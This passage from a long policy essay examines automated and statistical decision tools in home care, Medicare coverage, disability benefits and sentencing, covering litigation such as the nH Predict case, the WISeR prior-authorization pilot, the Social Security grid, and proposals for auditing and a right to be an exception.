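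An agency can run paired tests on its own reviewers, changing only the score in some old files and only a decisive fact in others. If decisions change with the score but not with the fact, the reviewers are simply approving the score. If reviewers override the score as often without the fact as with it, they are adding noise. The agency can also have reviewers record the fact behind each override and check later which kinds of facts led to better decisions. For bail, it would still need a way to account for people who were jailed, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

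The bail studies compare judges with models that use fixed fields, so they do not show how judges would compare with a language model given the details about the car door and the injured child. Posner and Saran compared judges with a language model, but on an appeal in which the facts were already settled. In Harris County, one defendant was able to tell the magistrate why he had missed court. If nobody had asked him before the decision, neither a judge nor a language model reading the file would have had his explanation.

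## What the record of deployed systems shows

When a system cannot collect an explanation like that defendant's, the person affected may have to sue to be heard. Much of what the public knows about deployed systems comes from lawsuits, which mix proven facts with accusations that no court has tested. The firmest findings concern home care for disabled people.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

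Arkansas pays attendants to help disabled and elderly people on Medicaid wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to decide how many hours of help to approve. After that, the nurse filled in a long questionnaire during the visit, and software used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. Under the new system she got 32.

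This was a fixed-input score. A nurse could see that someone needed more help than their group allowed, but her opinion no longer counted. A system of this kind scored the amputee whom an assessor had recorded as having no foot problems.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and his fellow plaintiffs from the state's new formula for setting hours of care. A trial judge struck down the formula the next year. The state lost because it had not properly told the public that the formula would replace nurses' judgment. Neither court held that a formula may never set a person's hours.

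The litigation also exposed errors in the software, which left out a part of the calculation that dealt with diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. These errors gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. The nurse had entered the decisive fact on the form, but the software mishandled it. A paired test of the diagnosis entry could have caught this before anyone lost care.

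Idaho set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that estimated each person's budget from their assessment answers and what the state had spent on other people. Many budgets fell in 2011, and when people asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the federal courts first required Idaho to explain its cuts better. Then, in 2016, the trial court ruled that the formula violated due process because its results were arbitrary. Idaho had discarded about two-thirds of the records gathered to build the formula because they contained errors or gaps. The court ordered regular testing, and the state later agreed in a settlement to develop a replacement.

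The Idaho ruling goes further than the Arkansas rulings because it concerns the quality of the numbers. But the judge objected to a bad formula, so a state with clean data and regular tests would have a much better defense, even if its formula still had no field for the facts that matter most in some people's cases.

Neither state could deny that its software set the amount of care people received, so an error in the software was also an error in their care. The insurers in the next group of cases deny that their software sets the amount of care.

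### Nursing stays and nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, the maker of the length-of-stay tool nH Predict, in 2020. Three years later, the estates of two patients sued both companies in federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint, summarized in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), alleges that the insurer stops paying when the tool predicts care should end.

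Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. In June, an orthopedic doctor put him in a removable boot and ordered intensive physical therapy. Around July 20, according to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage on the grounds that he did not need more days in a nursing facility and could safely leave. Lokken and his doctor were "dumbfounded." He appealed several times and lost. He and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died on July 17, 2023.

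Even if all of this is true, it does not show whether or how nH Predict affected the decision. Showing that would require the discharge date the tool predicted and a record of what the reviewer read. If the tool had predicted a discharge on July 20 and nobody had opened the therapy notes, the insurer would have treated Lokken as a typical man of 91 with a broken leg. The decision might also have been wrong if a physician read the notes and concluded that he had stopped improving, but then the software would not have been the cause.

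A UnitedHealth spokesman told Payerchin that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and that it helps the company tell families and facilities what care a patient may need. He said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. naviHealth gave a similar answer in Becker's *Feds to limit predictive tools for Medicare Advantage*, calling the predicted stays "estimates only." Providers and patient advocates in several states had reported what they called a "suspicious coincidence," in which coverage ended on the day the tool had predicted, even when the patient needed more care.

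The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove their account, and what they will have to prove is narrower than the publicity suggests. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains, the judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so a trial would be about who made the decisions. A physician who read Lokken's whole chart and misjudged it would have kept that promise. If a physician merely approved the predicted date, the court's reading of the contract would determine whether the promise was kept.

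UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the named plaintiffs alone and settle whether the tool had replaced physicians in their cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over much more. UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies for nursing-facility claims since 2017, two years before it says it began using the tool;
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
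- the savings it expected from buying naviHealth;
- performance, pay and discipline records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on the tool.

UnitedHealth does not have to produce nH Predict's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. Without these, the plaintiffs can't run edited patient files through the tool. But the main dispute is about what employees did with the predicted number, and a record showing that a coordinator was paid less when patients stayed past the predicted date would be better evidence of that than the source code. The court expressly left open whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

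The best official evidence so far is *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the court, the report confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

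That is a finding rather than a plaintiff's allegation, but it does not isolate the effect of the tool. UnitedHealthcare took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and the pandemic disrupted nursing facilities in the same years. Care after a hospital stay also includes inpatient rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, and a naviHealth employee has sworn that the company does not use nH Predict for either. Some of the extra denials may therefore have been for care where the tool was not used. A higher denial rate also does not measure how many of the denials were wrong.

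The case was still in its pretrial stage in August 2026. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth had just asked to add a defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year late. Expert reports were still to come, and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set September 14 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts on the class-action question.

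One way the plaintiffs measure damages is by how much members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. A jury could calculate that sum without deciding which patients needed more care. The lawsuit could end in a large award or a complete defeat without the public learning how often the denials were wrong.

Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky over the same tool. The main difference is that Humana used nH Predict as a customer of naviHealth, not its owner. The suit against Cigna in California concerns PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is on a list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. It makes no prediction about the patient. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting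 tool that speeds up payment to doctors. If the reported time is right, nothing beyond the codes for the diagnosis and the test or treatment could have influenced a typical denial, even though a physician signed it.

### Private reviewers in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization, meaning approval before a treatment. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under a pilot program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The program covers treatments that CMS thinks doctors overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. In each state, a private technology company uses AI to review the requests.

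The written rules allow facts about the patient to be considered at several points. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria, and a licensed clinician must review every refusal. A doctor may resubmit a refused request any number of times, with new evidence, and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor may also treat the patient without requesting approval first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. According to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), Medicare's claims contractor then pays or refuses based on the company's decision, and the ordinary appeals process applies to a denial.

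Nobody outside the companies knows much about what the software does with the medical file. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. They include contracts, status reports and complaints from doctors, but EFF still can't say what training data the systems rely on or whether anything protects patients from systematic errors. The public record therefore doesn't show whether a given company's software processes a doctor's letter in full or reduces it to a few fields.

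The payments are better documented. The highest share of savings that Terzo (2026) reports for a company in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* is 20 percent. At that rate, if a procedure costs Medicare $5,000 on average in a region, the company earns $1,000 for refusing a request and nothing for approving it, leaving aside a discount that CMS also applies. EFF found in the program's reporting guide that low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a company with poor scores would still earn at least $900.

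CMS answers that its rules discourage wrong refusals. A company is paid at most once per patient for each service, bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and gets nothing for a refusal that someone later overturns. CMS can also withhold payments or expel a company for poor performance. These restraints are real, but the loss of payment after a reversal works only if somebody challenges the refusal. If doctors successfully contest one wrong refusal in ten, the company keeps its payment for the other nine unless an audit catches them.

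The early record shows that the program often failed at basic administration, before individual judgment became an issue. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no prior authorization decision letters to doctors or patients. Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS also wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions." Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

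That may be true of the review itself, but a doctor who gets a letter with no reasons can't tell which fact the reviewer missed, so the right to resubmit is much less useful. The hearing is therefore inadequate even if every refusal was medically correct.

In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software worked fully, and EFF quotes it as calling this "the only path available." Automatic approval gave patients no reason to complain, but it involved no more individual assessment than automatic refusal would have. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that anyone read the files.

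The number of refusals is uncertain. Terzo reports from the released records that two companies refused 5,944 requests in three months. EFF, which obtained the records, cites a March 30 status report and says that two companies refused more than 20,000 in the program's first three months. Neither account explains the difference. If both refer to the same two companies, one figure must be wrong or count something else, such as repeated requests. The status reports were emails from Medicare's claims contractors, not published statistics. In June, 31 House Democrats complained that CMS "has not yet released comprehensive data," according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

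Even an agreed count of refusals would mean little without the total number of requests. A count of 5,944 would be about 74% of 8,000 requests but about 10% of 60,000. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), the lawmakers asked how many requests the companies had approved, refused and dismissed. Dismissals matter because a company that dismisses a request over a missing form may not count it as refused, even though the patient still has no approval for treatment.

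Approval rates are partly known for two companies, and they differ widely. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission, rising to 84 percent after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The review therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that did not pass at first, so Cohere's physicians were evidently not just confirming the first result. It would help to know whether they read the same file differently, which would point to a weakness in the screening, or got new documents from the requesting doctor, which would point to a weakness in the paperwork.

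The program reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 7 percent in the six states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Use of other services in the program fell by 22 percent in the six states and by 4 percent elsewhere. The difference between the six states and the rest of the country was not statistically significant for services that CMS had planned to include but never did, which makes it more likely that the program caused the drop. The effect faded between the first and second quarters.

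The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. A company that refused a random fifth of patients could have produced a similar fall. Some of the fall may also have come from doctors who stopped asking for approval, or from patients who were still waiting. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks. One request in the EFF records went unanswered for 83 days.

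CMS has some evidence from an earlier program that refusals need not do harm. The program required prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, and the Federal Register (2025) notice that launched WISeR reported no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. This is useful evidence about patients as a group, but those measures would miss most of the harm from a wrongly refused back injection, which is pain. Doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying at their bedside while they waited. Such reports show that some people suffered, but not how many. As Hanson notes, the government's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

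### What reversals on appeal can prove

Critics of these systems often rely on how often denials are overturned on appeal. The complaint in Lokken's case alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time and, on that basis, that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, which undermines the claimed error rate because the appealed denials may not be representative of the rest.

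Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims. At 0.2 percent, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. If we accept that the appeals came out right, 18 denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nothing is known about the other 9,980. If all of those were right, the share of wrong denials is 18 in 10,000, or 0.18 percent. If all of them were wrong, it is 9,998 in 10,000, or 99.98 percent. In general, if a share *a* of denials goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of wrong denials lies between

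*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*)

Inferring from a 90 percent success rate on appeal that 90 percent of all denials were wrong assumes that patients who appeal are like those who don't, which is probably false. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 denials are wrong, and 18 of those 3,000 patients appeal (0.6 percent), along with 2 of the other 7,000 (0.03 percent). If only the 18 win, 90 percent of appeals succeed although only 30 percent of the denials were wrong. The success rate on appeal is more likely to overstate the share of wrong denials than to understate it, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal and can more easily get a doctor's support. It can also understate that share, because the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal.

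The alleged appeal rate of 0.2 percent also needs checking. It matches a figure that KFF, the health policy research group, had published about a different market, the plans people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. Medicare Advantage patients seem to appeal far more often. Terzo links to a report that these insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, that nine in ten went unappealed and that four in five appeals succeeded. At those rates, patients appeal 1,000 of every 10,000 denials and get 800 overturned, so the share of wrong denials lies between 8 and 98 percent. Fifty times as many appeals lower the top of the range only a little, but they raise the bottom to a worrying level. At least 8 percent of the 4.1 million denials, or about 330,000, would be wrong.

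Even these limits depend on every appeal decision being correct. Lokken lost his appeals, so the calculation would count his denial as right, which his family disputes. A successful appeal also may not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a better letter or the patient may have got worse in the meantime.

Winning one appeal also doesn't guarantee that a patient will get the care he needs. Dale Tetzloff, the other patient in the original complaint, had a stroke at 74, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days. A table of appeals would list one success for Tetzloff, but his family says his care cost more than $70,000 over ten months.

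Comparing reversal rates between programs is risky for the same reasons. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that 67 percent of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage and 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers. The Medicaid rate may be lower because poorer patients have less help preparing an appeal, so it doesn't show that Medicaid insurers make fewer mistakes. In WISeR, doctors can correct many refusals by resubmitting the request. If the strongest cases leave the process that way, few of the remaining appeals will succeed, even if many of the first decisions were wrong.

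A high reversal rate can't establish the error rate, but it is still a good reason to investigate. It shows that many of the people who appealed got a different answer, and an insurer that sees 18 of 20 denials overturned should want to know why.

### Data that would settle the question

An auditor could narrow the range of 0.18 to 99.98 percent by drawing 400 of the 10,000 denials at random and giving the files to clinicians who know neither the outcome nor the tool's prediction. If they judge 120 of the denials wrong, the estimate is 30 percent, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the true share of wrong denials is probably between 25 and 35 percent. As with the cases in a paired test, at least two clinicians should judge each file separately.

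The auditor should have reviewers judge each file first as it stood on the day of the decision, then again after a call to the nursing facility. The first judgment tests how the insurer used the facts it had, and the second reveals facts it never asked for. The sample should also include approvals, or an insurer could get a perfect score by approving everything, as Innovaccer planned to do.

CMS already says it will regularly audit the WISeR companies' decisions against Medicare's criteria. The House Democrats asked when the agency would share the results of the first audit. If CMS chose the files at random, the public would learn more from the published results than from any count of refusals.

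A random review can find wrong decisions but can't show whether a tool caused them. For nH Predict, the obvious check is to compare the date coverage ended with the date the tool predicted. Some agreement is expected, since a good prediction will often be close, but recoveries vary. The six past patients in the hip-fracture example stayed an average of 17 days, and only one stayed exactly 17. If an insurer stopped paying on day 17 for five out of six such patients, it would be following the prediction, because their recoveries could not have been so uniform.

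UnitedHealth could reply that facilities plan discharges around the estimate, as naviHealth says they should, so patients are ready to leave on the predicted day. To test this, an expert could pick out patients whose charts record a serious new problem after the prediction, such as pneumonia on day 12. Their stays should run longer than predicted. If their coverage still ended on the predicted day as often as other patients' coverage did, the new problems did not affect the decisions. The expert could also check what happened when the tool was updated. If an update shortened the predictions for a certain kind of patient by two days, and coverage for those patients then ended two days sooner with no change in their health, the tool was determining when coverage ended, regardless of who signed the decisions.

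The insurer's logs could show how often reviewers departed from the prediction, and why. A rate near zero over thousands of patients would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool is only a guide. A high rate would support UnitedHealth's account but, as the research on bail judges makes clear, would not show that the departures were good. If the logs also recorded the fact behind each departure, an auditor could look for patients with the same fact in their charts whose coverage still ended on the predicted day.

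## When general rules and statistics are enough

Auditing every file would be expensive, and some questions in a file have the same answer for everyone. The U.S. federal disability program has handled such questions separately since the late 1970s. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits in 1979. Under the Social Security Act, she qualified only if she could not do her old job or, given her age, education and work experience, any other substantial work in the national economy.

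The agency used to call vocational experts to hearings to testify about the jobs a claimant could still do. Critics complained that these experts treated similar people differently. In 1978 the agency published a table, usually called the grid, to answer that question for common combinations of age, education, experience and physical capacity. Campbell lost under the grid, and in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that it was valid.

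### One decision by the grid

An administrative law judge, the official who hears these claims, first made findings about Campbell herself. He found that she could no longer work as a maid but could still do "light work", which means lifting 10 pounds often and 20 pounds sometimes. She was 52, had a limited education and had held only unskilled jobs. She had trouble speaking and writing English but could read it fairly well. The judge then looked up this combination in the grid, the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404—Medical-Vocational Guidelines*. The table below uses the grid's current text.

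| Findings about the claimant | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age 52, limited education, unskilled past work, can do light work | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| The same, but can do only sedentary work | 201.09 | Disabled |
| The same as the first, but illiterate | 202.09 | Disabled |
| The same as the first, but aged 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |

The Court divided the decision into two questions. How much Campbell could lift was a fact about her, and the judge had to settle it on evidence at her hearing. The number of light, unskilled jobs in the country was "not unique to each claimant", and having an expert testify about it in every case would not make the answer fairer. People had filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 1981, and more than a quarter of a million of them needed a hearing.

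A claimant may also dispute any finding, and a grid rule applies only if every finding matches it. If a claimant has limitations unrelated to strength, such as those caused by a mental illness, and does not already qualify as disabled under the grid, the judge must consider all the relevant facts.

Campbell's hearing shows how much still depends on the personal findings. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another had reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, but the judge rejected that report. If he had believed it, the same grid would have given her benefits. When Campbell told him that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, he replied "Uh-huh" and remarked that she had stood up several times. He never asked how much she could lift. Justice Marshall wrote that nobody had explained to Campbell, who had no lawyer, what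 "light work" meant. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of severe emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

The line between general and personal facts is less clear than the Court's opinion suggests. The grid counts jobs, but it is also based on an assumption that people adapt less easily to new work once they are 50, and less easily still at 55. That is a generalization about people, and Campbell may have adapted more or less easily than others her age. One federal appeals court had accepted the grid in general but found its treatment of age arbitrary. The Supreme Court noted that Campbell's case did not raise the issue. Under the regulations, judges are not to apply the age categories "mechanically in a borderline situation", which reduces the problem a little.

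*Campbell* gives an agency some room to use a population-trained model, depending on what the model estimates. A model that estimates how many light jobs exist would serve the same purpose as the grid. But using data on other maids with bad backs to estimate how much Campbell could lift would replace a finding that had to be based on evidence about her. The Court also relied on the agency's having tested its general facts in a public rulemaking, which a company that keeps its model's weights secret has not done.

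### Whether the general facts are still true

A general fact can become false for every claimant, and evidence about one claimant's back will not correct it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) reports that the Department of Labor last updated the grid's main source on jobs, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in 1991. Among insured workers who applied in 2022 and were denied, 35.8 percent lost because the agency decided they could adjust to other work.

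The Social Security Administration has spent more than $300 million on replacement occupational data. Its *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* cites research finding that updating such data every five to ten years is enough. New figures from about 60,000 workplaces came out in February 2024, but the agency needs new regulations before it can use them.

The Social Security Administration drafted changes to its disability rules in 2025. ProPublica reported that the draft would have updated the job data and also removed age almost entirely from these decisions, which could have led to denials for at least 830,000 people, mostly older manual workers. In November 2025 White House officials told disability advocates that they had dropped the plan, but there was no public announcement. Axios' *Social Security not planning major disability overhaul amid criticism* (2025) quotes a statement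 that the White House "has not seen any such proposal". Government Executive (2025) reported that the update to the job data was dropped along with the change on age, and that the agency's commissioner offered no clear plan for reviving it.

The grid appears to be unchanged in late 2026. The Social Security Administration's *SSA 2026 Regulatory Plan* includes new medical criteria for heart disease, replacing a version from 2006, but mentions no revision of the grid. The heart criteria took effect on October 30, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Cardiovascular Disorder Listings Effective October 30, 2026* (2026). Two days earlier, the agency clarified its instructions for people who can do some sedentary jobs but not the full range, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026). Those instructions concern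 claimants whom the grid does not fit and do not change its rules.

### A list with no way around it

The heart criteria belong to a second shortcut, a list of medical conditions that the agency treats as disabling without asking about jobs. Adults whose conditions match the list get benefits, and the agency assesses what other adults can still do. In the late 1980s, about a quarter of adult claimants qualified through that later assessment. The agency did not offer children this assessment, so it denied a child's claim if the condition neither matched nor equaled a listed one.

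In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that officials could not decide children's disability claims solely by a list of medical conditions. The statute promised benefits to a child whose condition was of "comparable severity" to one that would disable an adult. But a child whose growth problem fell just short of one listing and whose IQ was just above the cutoff in another could not qualify, however badly the two conditions together affected daily life. The government argued that a list was the only practicable method, because children have no jobs against which to measure their abilities. The Court replied that an official can ask how a child walks, washes, dresses, plays and gets on at school.

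The justices added that even a longer and more generous list would fail, because only comparing evidence with a "fixed, finite set of medical criteria" cannot account for every combination of illnesses and its effect on a particular child. A score calculated from a fixed set of inputs has the same limitation.

Yet the agency had set the children's list at the same level of severity as the adults' list, which was lawful. The agency used the adults' list only to grant benefits early, but it used the children's list both to grant benefits and to refuse them, with no later step to correct mistakes.

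In *Supplemental Security Income; Determining Disability for a Child Under Age 18*, the Social Security Administration responded by introducing an individualized assessment of how children function. Congress removed the "comparable severity" standard in 1996, according to the agency's *Supplemental security income*, so *Zebley* no longer sets the test for children's claims. It never gave anyone a constitutional right to individual assessment. Its reasoning still applies where a statute requires an agency to consider how a condition affects a particular person and the agency relies only on a list.

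### The right to be an exception

Many decisions fall under no such statute. Cen and Raghavan propose a right to be an exception that would cover any learned rule, and their reasons go beyond the four causes described earlier (rare cases, formulas that are too simple, changed conditions and missing facts). Human decision makers also produce exceptions, but different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten recruiters has a 60 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If all ten follow the same model and it wrongly rejects her, that chance is 100 percent.

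Such mistakes can also perpetuate themselves. If several welfare agencies use a model that wrongly flags the same few people as likely frauds, those people never receive benefits. The next model is then trained on the records of people who did, so it has no data showing that the flags were wrong.

Under the proposed right, a decision maker may harm someone on the strength of a learned rule only after taking enough care to rule out that the person is an exception. When the possible harm is great, the decision maker has to start by presuming that the person is one. How much care is enough depends on three factors:

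- **Harm:** how badly the decision could hurt the person. This comes first, because it sets the standard for the other two.
- **Individualization:** how much of the relevant information about the person the decision uses.
- **Uncertainty:** how much remains unknown after the decision maker has used that information.

Uncertainty is a separate factor because some of it will remain no matter how much anyone learns. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because the child might one day commit murder. Even if the official knew everything about the baby, confinement would be unjustified, since nearly everything that will shape the child's conduct has yet to happen.

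Whether a prediction was correct does not by itself show whether the decision maker complied with the right, since even a judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would be right about some of them. Cen and Raghavan therefore object to the use of accuracy in *Loomis* to defend the risk score, because a figure for the average defendant does not show that the score suited Eric Loomis. They would let people contest a decision in three stages, modeled on American employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision maker neglected one of the factors. The decision maker may answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or caused disproportionate harm to others. The person can still win by pointing to a better procedure without those drawbacks.

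The premise that learned rules have fixed inputs no longer holds, because a language model can read a whole file. Cen and Raghavan suggest that a developer could demonstrate individualization by reporting the model's input variables. For a model that reads the whole file, the report would list everything in it, which would not show that the decision was individualized. As the drug-safety experiments showed, a model can receive every decisive fact and still give the wrong answer, so the developer would have to report the results of paired tests instead. Language models also reduce the staff time needed to read files, so an agency will find it harder to argue that it lacks the staff to open every chart.

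### How sure is sure enough

Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other work. A simple calculation shows how it could set the required certainty. Let *p* be the chance that the person is an exception, *H* the harm of wrongly burdening an exception, and *C* the cost of wrongly sparing someone who fits the rule. Burdening the person does less expected harm than sparing them if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

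*p* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose that wrongly ending the hip-fracture patient's care is nine times as bad as paying for days she does not need. The insurer should then stop only if the chance that she still needs skilled care is below 1 in 10. In the earlier example, 95 percent of similar patients were ready to leave by day 17. Based on that statistic alone, her chance of still needing care is 5 percent, so the insurer should stop. The nurse's note about coughing raises the chance to 14 percent, so the insurer should continue. A base rate can therefore meet the threshold and still be a bad reason to act if the chart is available and could change the decision.

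The same figures can be used to calculate how much individual review is worth spending on. Suppose an unneeded extension costs $2,000, so that a wrongful stop does harm equivalent to $18,000. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 still need care. A reviewer who reads every chart finds 30 of them, preventing $540,000 of harm, but also wrongly extends the stays of 100 others, at a cost of $200,000. The net benefit is $340,000, or $340 per chart, so the review is worthwhile if reading a chart costs less than that. A review like this could not recover its cost in a dispute over a $20 parking fine.

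The calculation can't settle everything. Nobody can reliably put a monetary value on a year in prison, and the average loss can be low even when the same unusual people keep bearing it. Reversibility also matters. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan and corrects itself a week later, most of the harm may disappear, whereas a frail patient who misses three weeks of rehabilitation may never walk as well again. It also matters who bears the delay during a review. An insurer that keeps paying until the review is finished bears the expense, but when treatment can't start without approval, the patient has to wait.

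An agency can rely more heavily on a general rule when people can present contrary facts, because those who know they are exceptions can identify themselves. But to do so, they need to know which facts matter. Campbell had a formal right to show that she could not do light work, but it was of little use to her because nobody told her what light work was.

### Four decisions

The simplest of the four is a preventive screening invitation. Suppose a health service writes to everyone aged 50 to 74 to offer a test for bowel cancer. Age is a crude guide to anyone's risk, but it is enough here because the recipient can ignore the letter, and a doctor can discuss the person's own history before any invasive procedure. The more serious mistake is to miss someone who gets no letter, such as a 45-year-old man whose mother and brother had the disease. The service does not need to interview every 45-year-old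 to find him, but it does need to let him ask for the test, because an age limit that also bars people who ask works as a refusal, like the children's list in *Zebley*.

Disagreement between models is also tolerable at this stage. Pate and colleagues found that models disagree over who qualifies for a statin, but this does little harm if the threshold only decides whom a clinic contacts. It would do more harm if software refused the prescription to a woman whose estimated risk was 9.9 percent, just below the threshold.

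Automatic approval of care is nearly as easy to justify, because the statistic works in the patient's favor. The adult disability list works this way, and California's law allows automatic approvals because only denials are reserved for licensed professionals. Mistaken approvals waste money and expose some patients to treatment they don't need, so an insurer should have clinicians check a random sample and exclude procedures that are dangerous when unnecessary from automatic approval.

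Automatic approval can be unfair to patients whose requests still need review. Suppose a system approves 80 percent of requests immediately and sends the rest to reviewers who take four weeks. The patients who wait will tend to be those with rare conditions or unusual combinations of conditions. A short deadline for reviewing the remaining 20 percent would remove most of this unfairness without slowing the other approvals.

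Whether a general rule is enough to deny care depends on the reason for the denial. An insurer can decide once, for all patients, that a drug does not work for a certain disease, since there is little point in reviewing the same evidence for each request. A patient should still be able to show that she has a different disease. But whether the woman with the broken hip needs skilled nursing on day 17 depends on her own condition. The insurer can use her predicted stay to schedule a review, but should not let it decide the result, because a mistake may do permanent harm, her chart is already available, and most patients never appeal. Medicare's rule is much the same.

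Prison sentencing is the hardest case for statistics, although general rules have a proper place in it. A legislature can set the range of sentences for burglary because how seriously society regards the crime doesn't depend on the individual burglar. But establishing what a particular defendant did, and why, requires evidence about that defendant. A risk score is a poor ground for lengthening a sentence because its forecast may reach years ahead, and much of the uncertainty will remain however well the model uses the defendant's file. The defendant can correct an error in his own record but can't easily dispute how thousands of strangers behaved, and nobody can give back the time he served if the forecast was wrong.

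Using a score to divert low-risk people from prison is easier to defend, but if a program has 100 places, each one given to a defendant with a good score is unavailable to someone else. A court should let a defendant with a bad score present facts that the score omits before refusing him a place.

### Inconsistency and bias

Every exception gives an official a chance to treat similar people differently. The Social Security Administration's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) gives consistency as the grid's purpose. Evidence from bail courts strengthens the objection to exceptions, since most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the score when they used their discretion. Discretion may also favor people who have good lawyers or remind the judge of himself. Someone who accepts Schauer's view that all judgment relies on generalization could add that individual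 assessment replaces a published generalization with the official's own unpublished one.

This is a strong case for using rules on general questions and statistics when mistakes are minor. It is weaker elsewhere, because a rule often moves discretion instead of removing it. The grid made the last step of Campbell's case consistent, but her result depended on a judge's choice between two doctors. Cen and Raghavan describe the same shift in criminal law. Mandatory minimum sentences were supposed to make punishment fairer and more predictable, but they gave power to prosecutors, who could choose a charge to obtain a guilty plea and did not have to explain the choice. When death was the automatic sentence for murder, some juries refused to convict.

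Consistency is also less valuable when the rule gives someone the wrong result. Under the listings-only approach, two children with the same unlisted disease got the same answer, which was wrong for both if the disease was severe enough.

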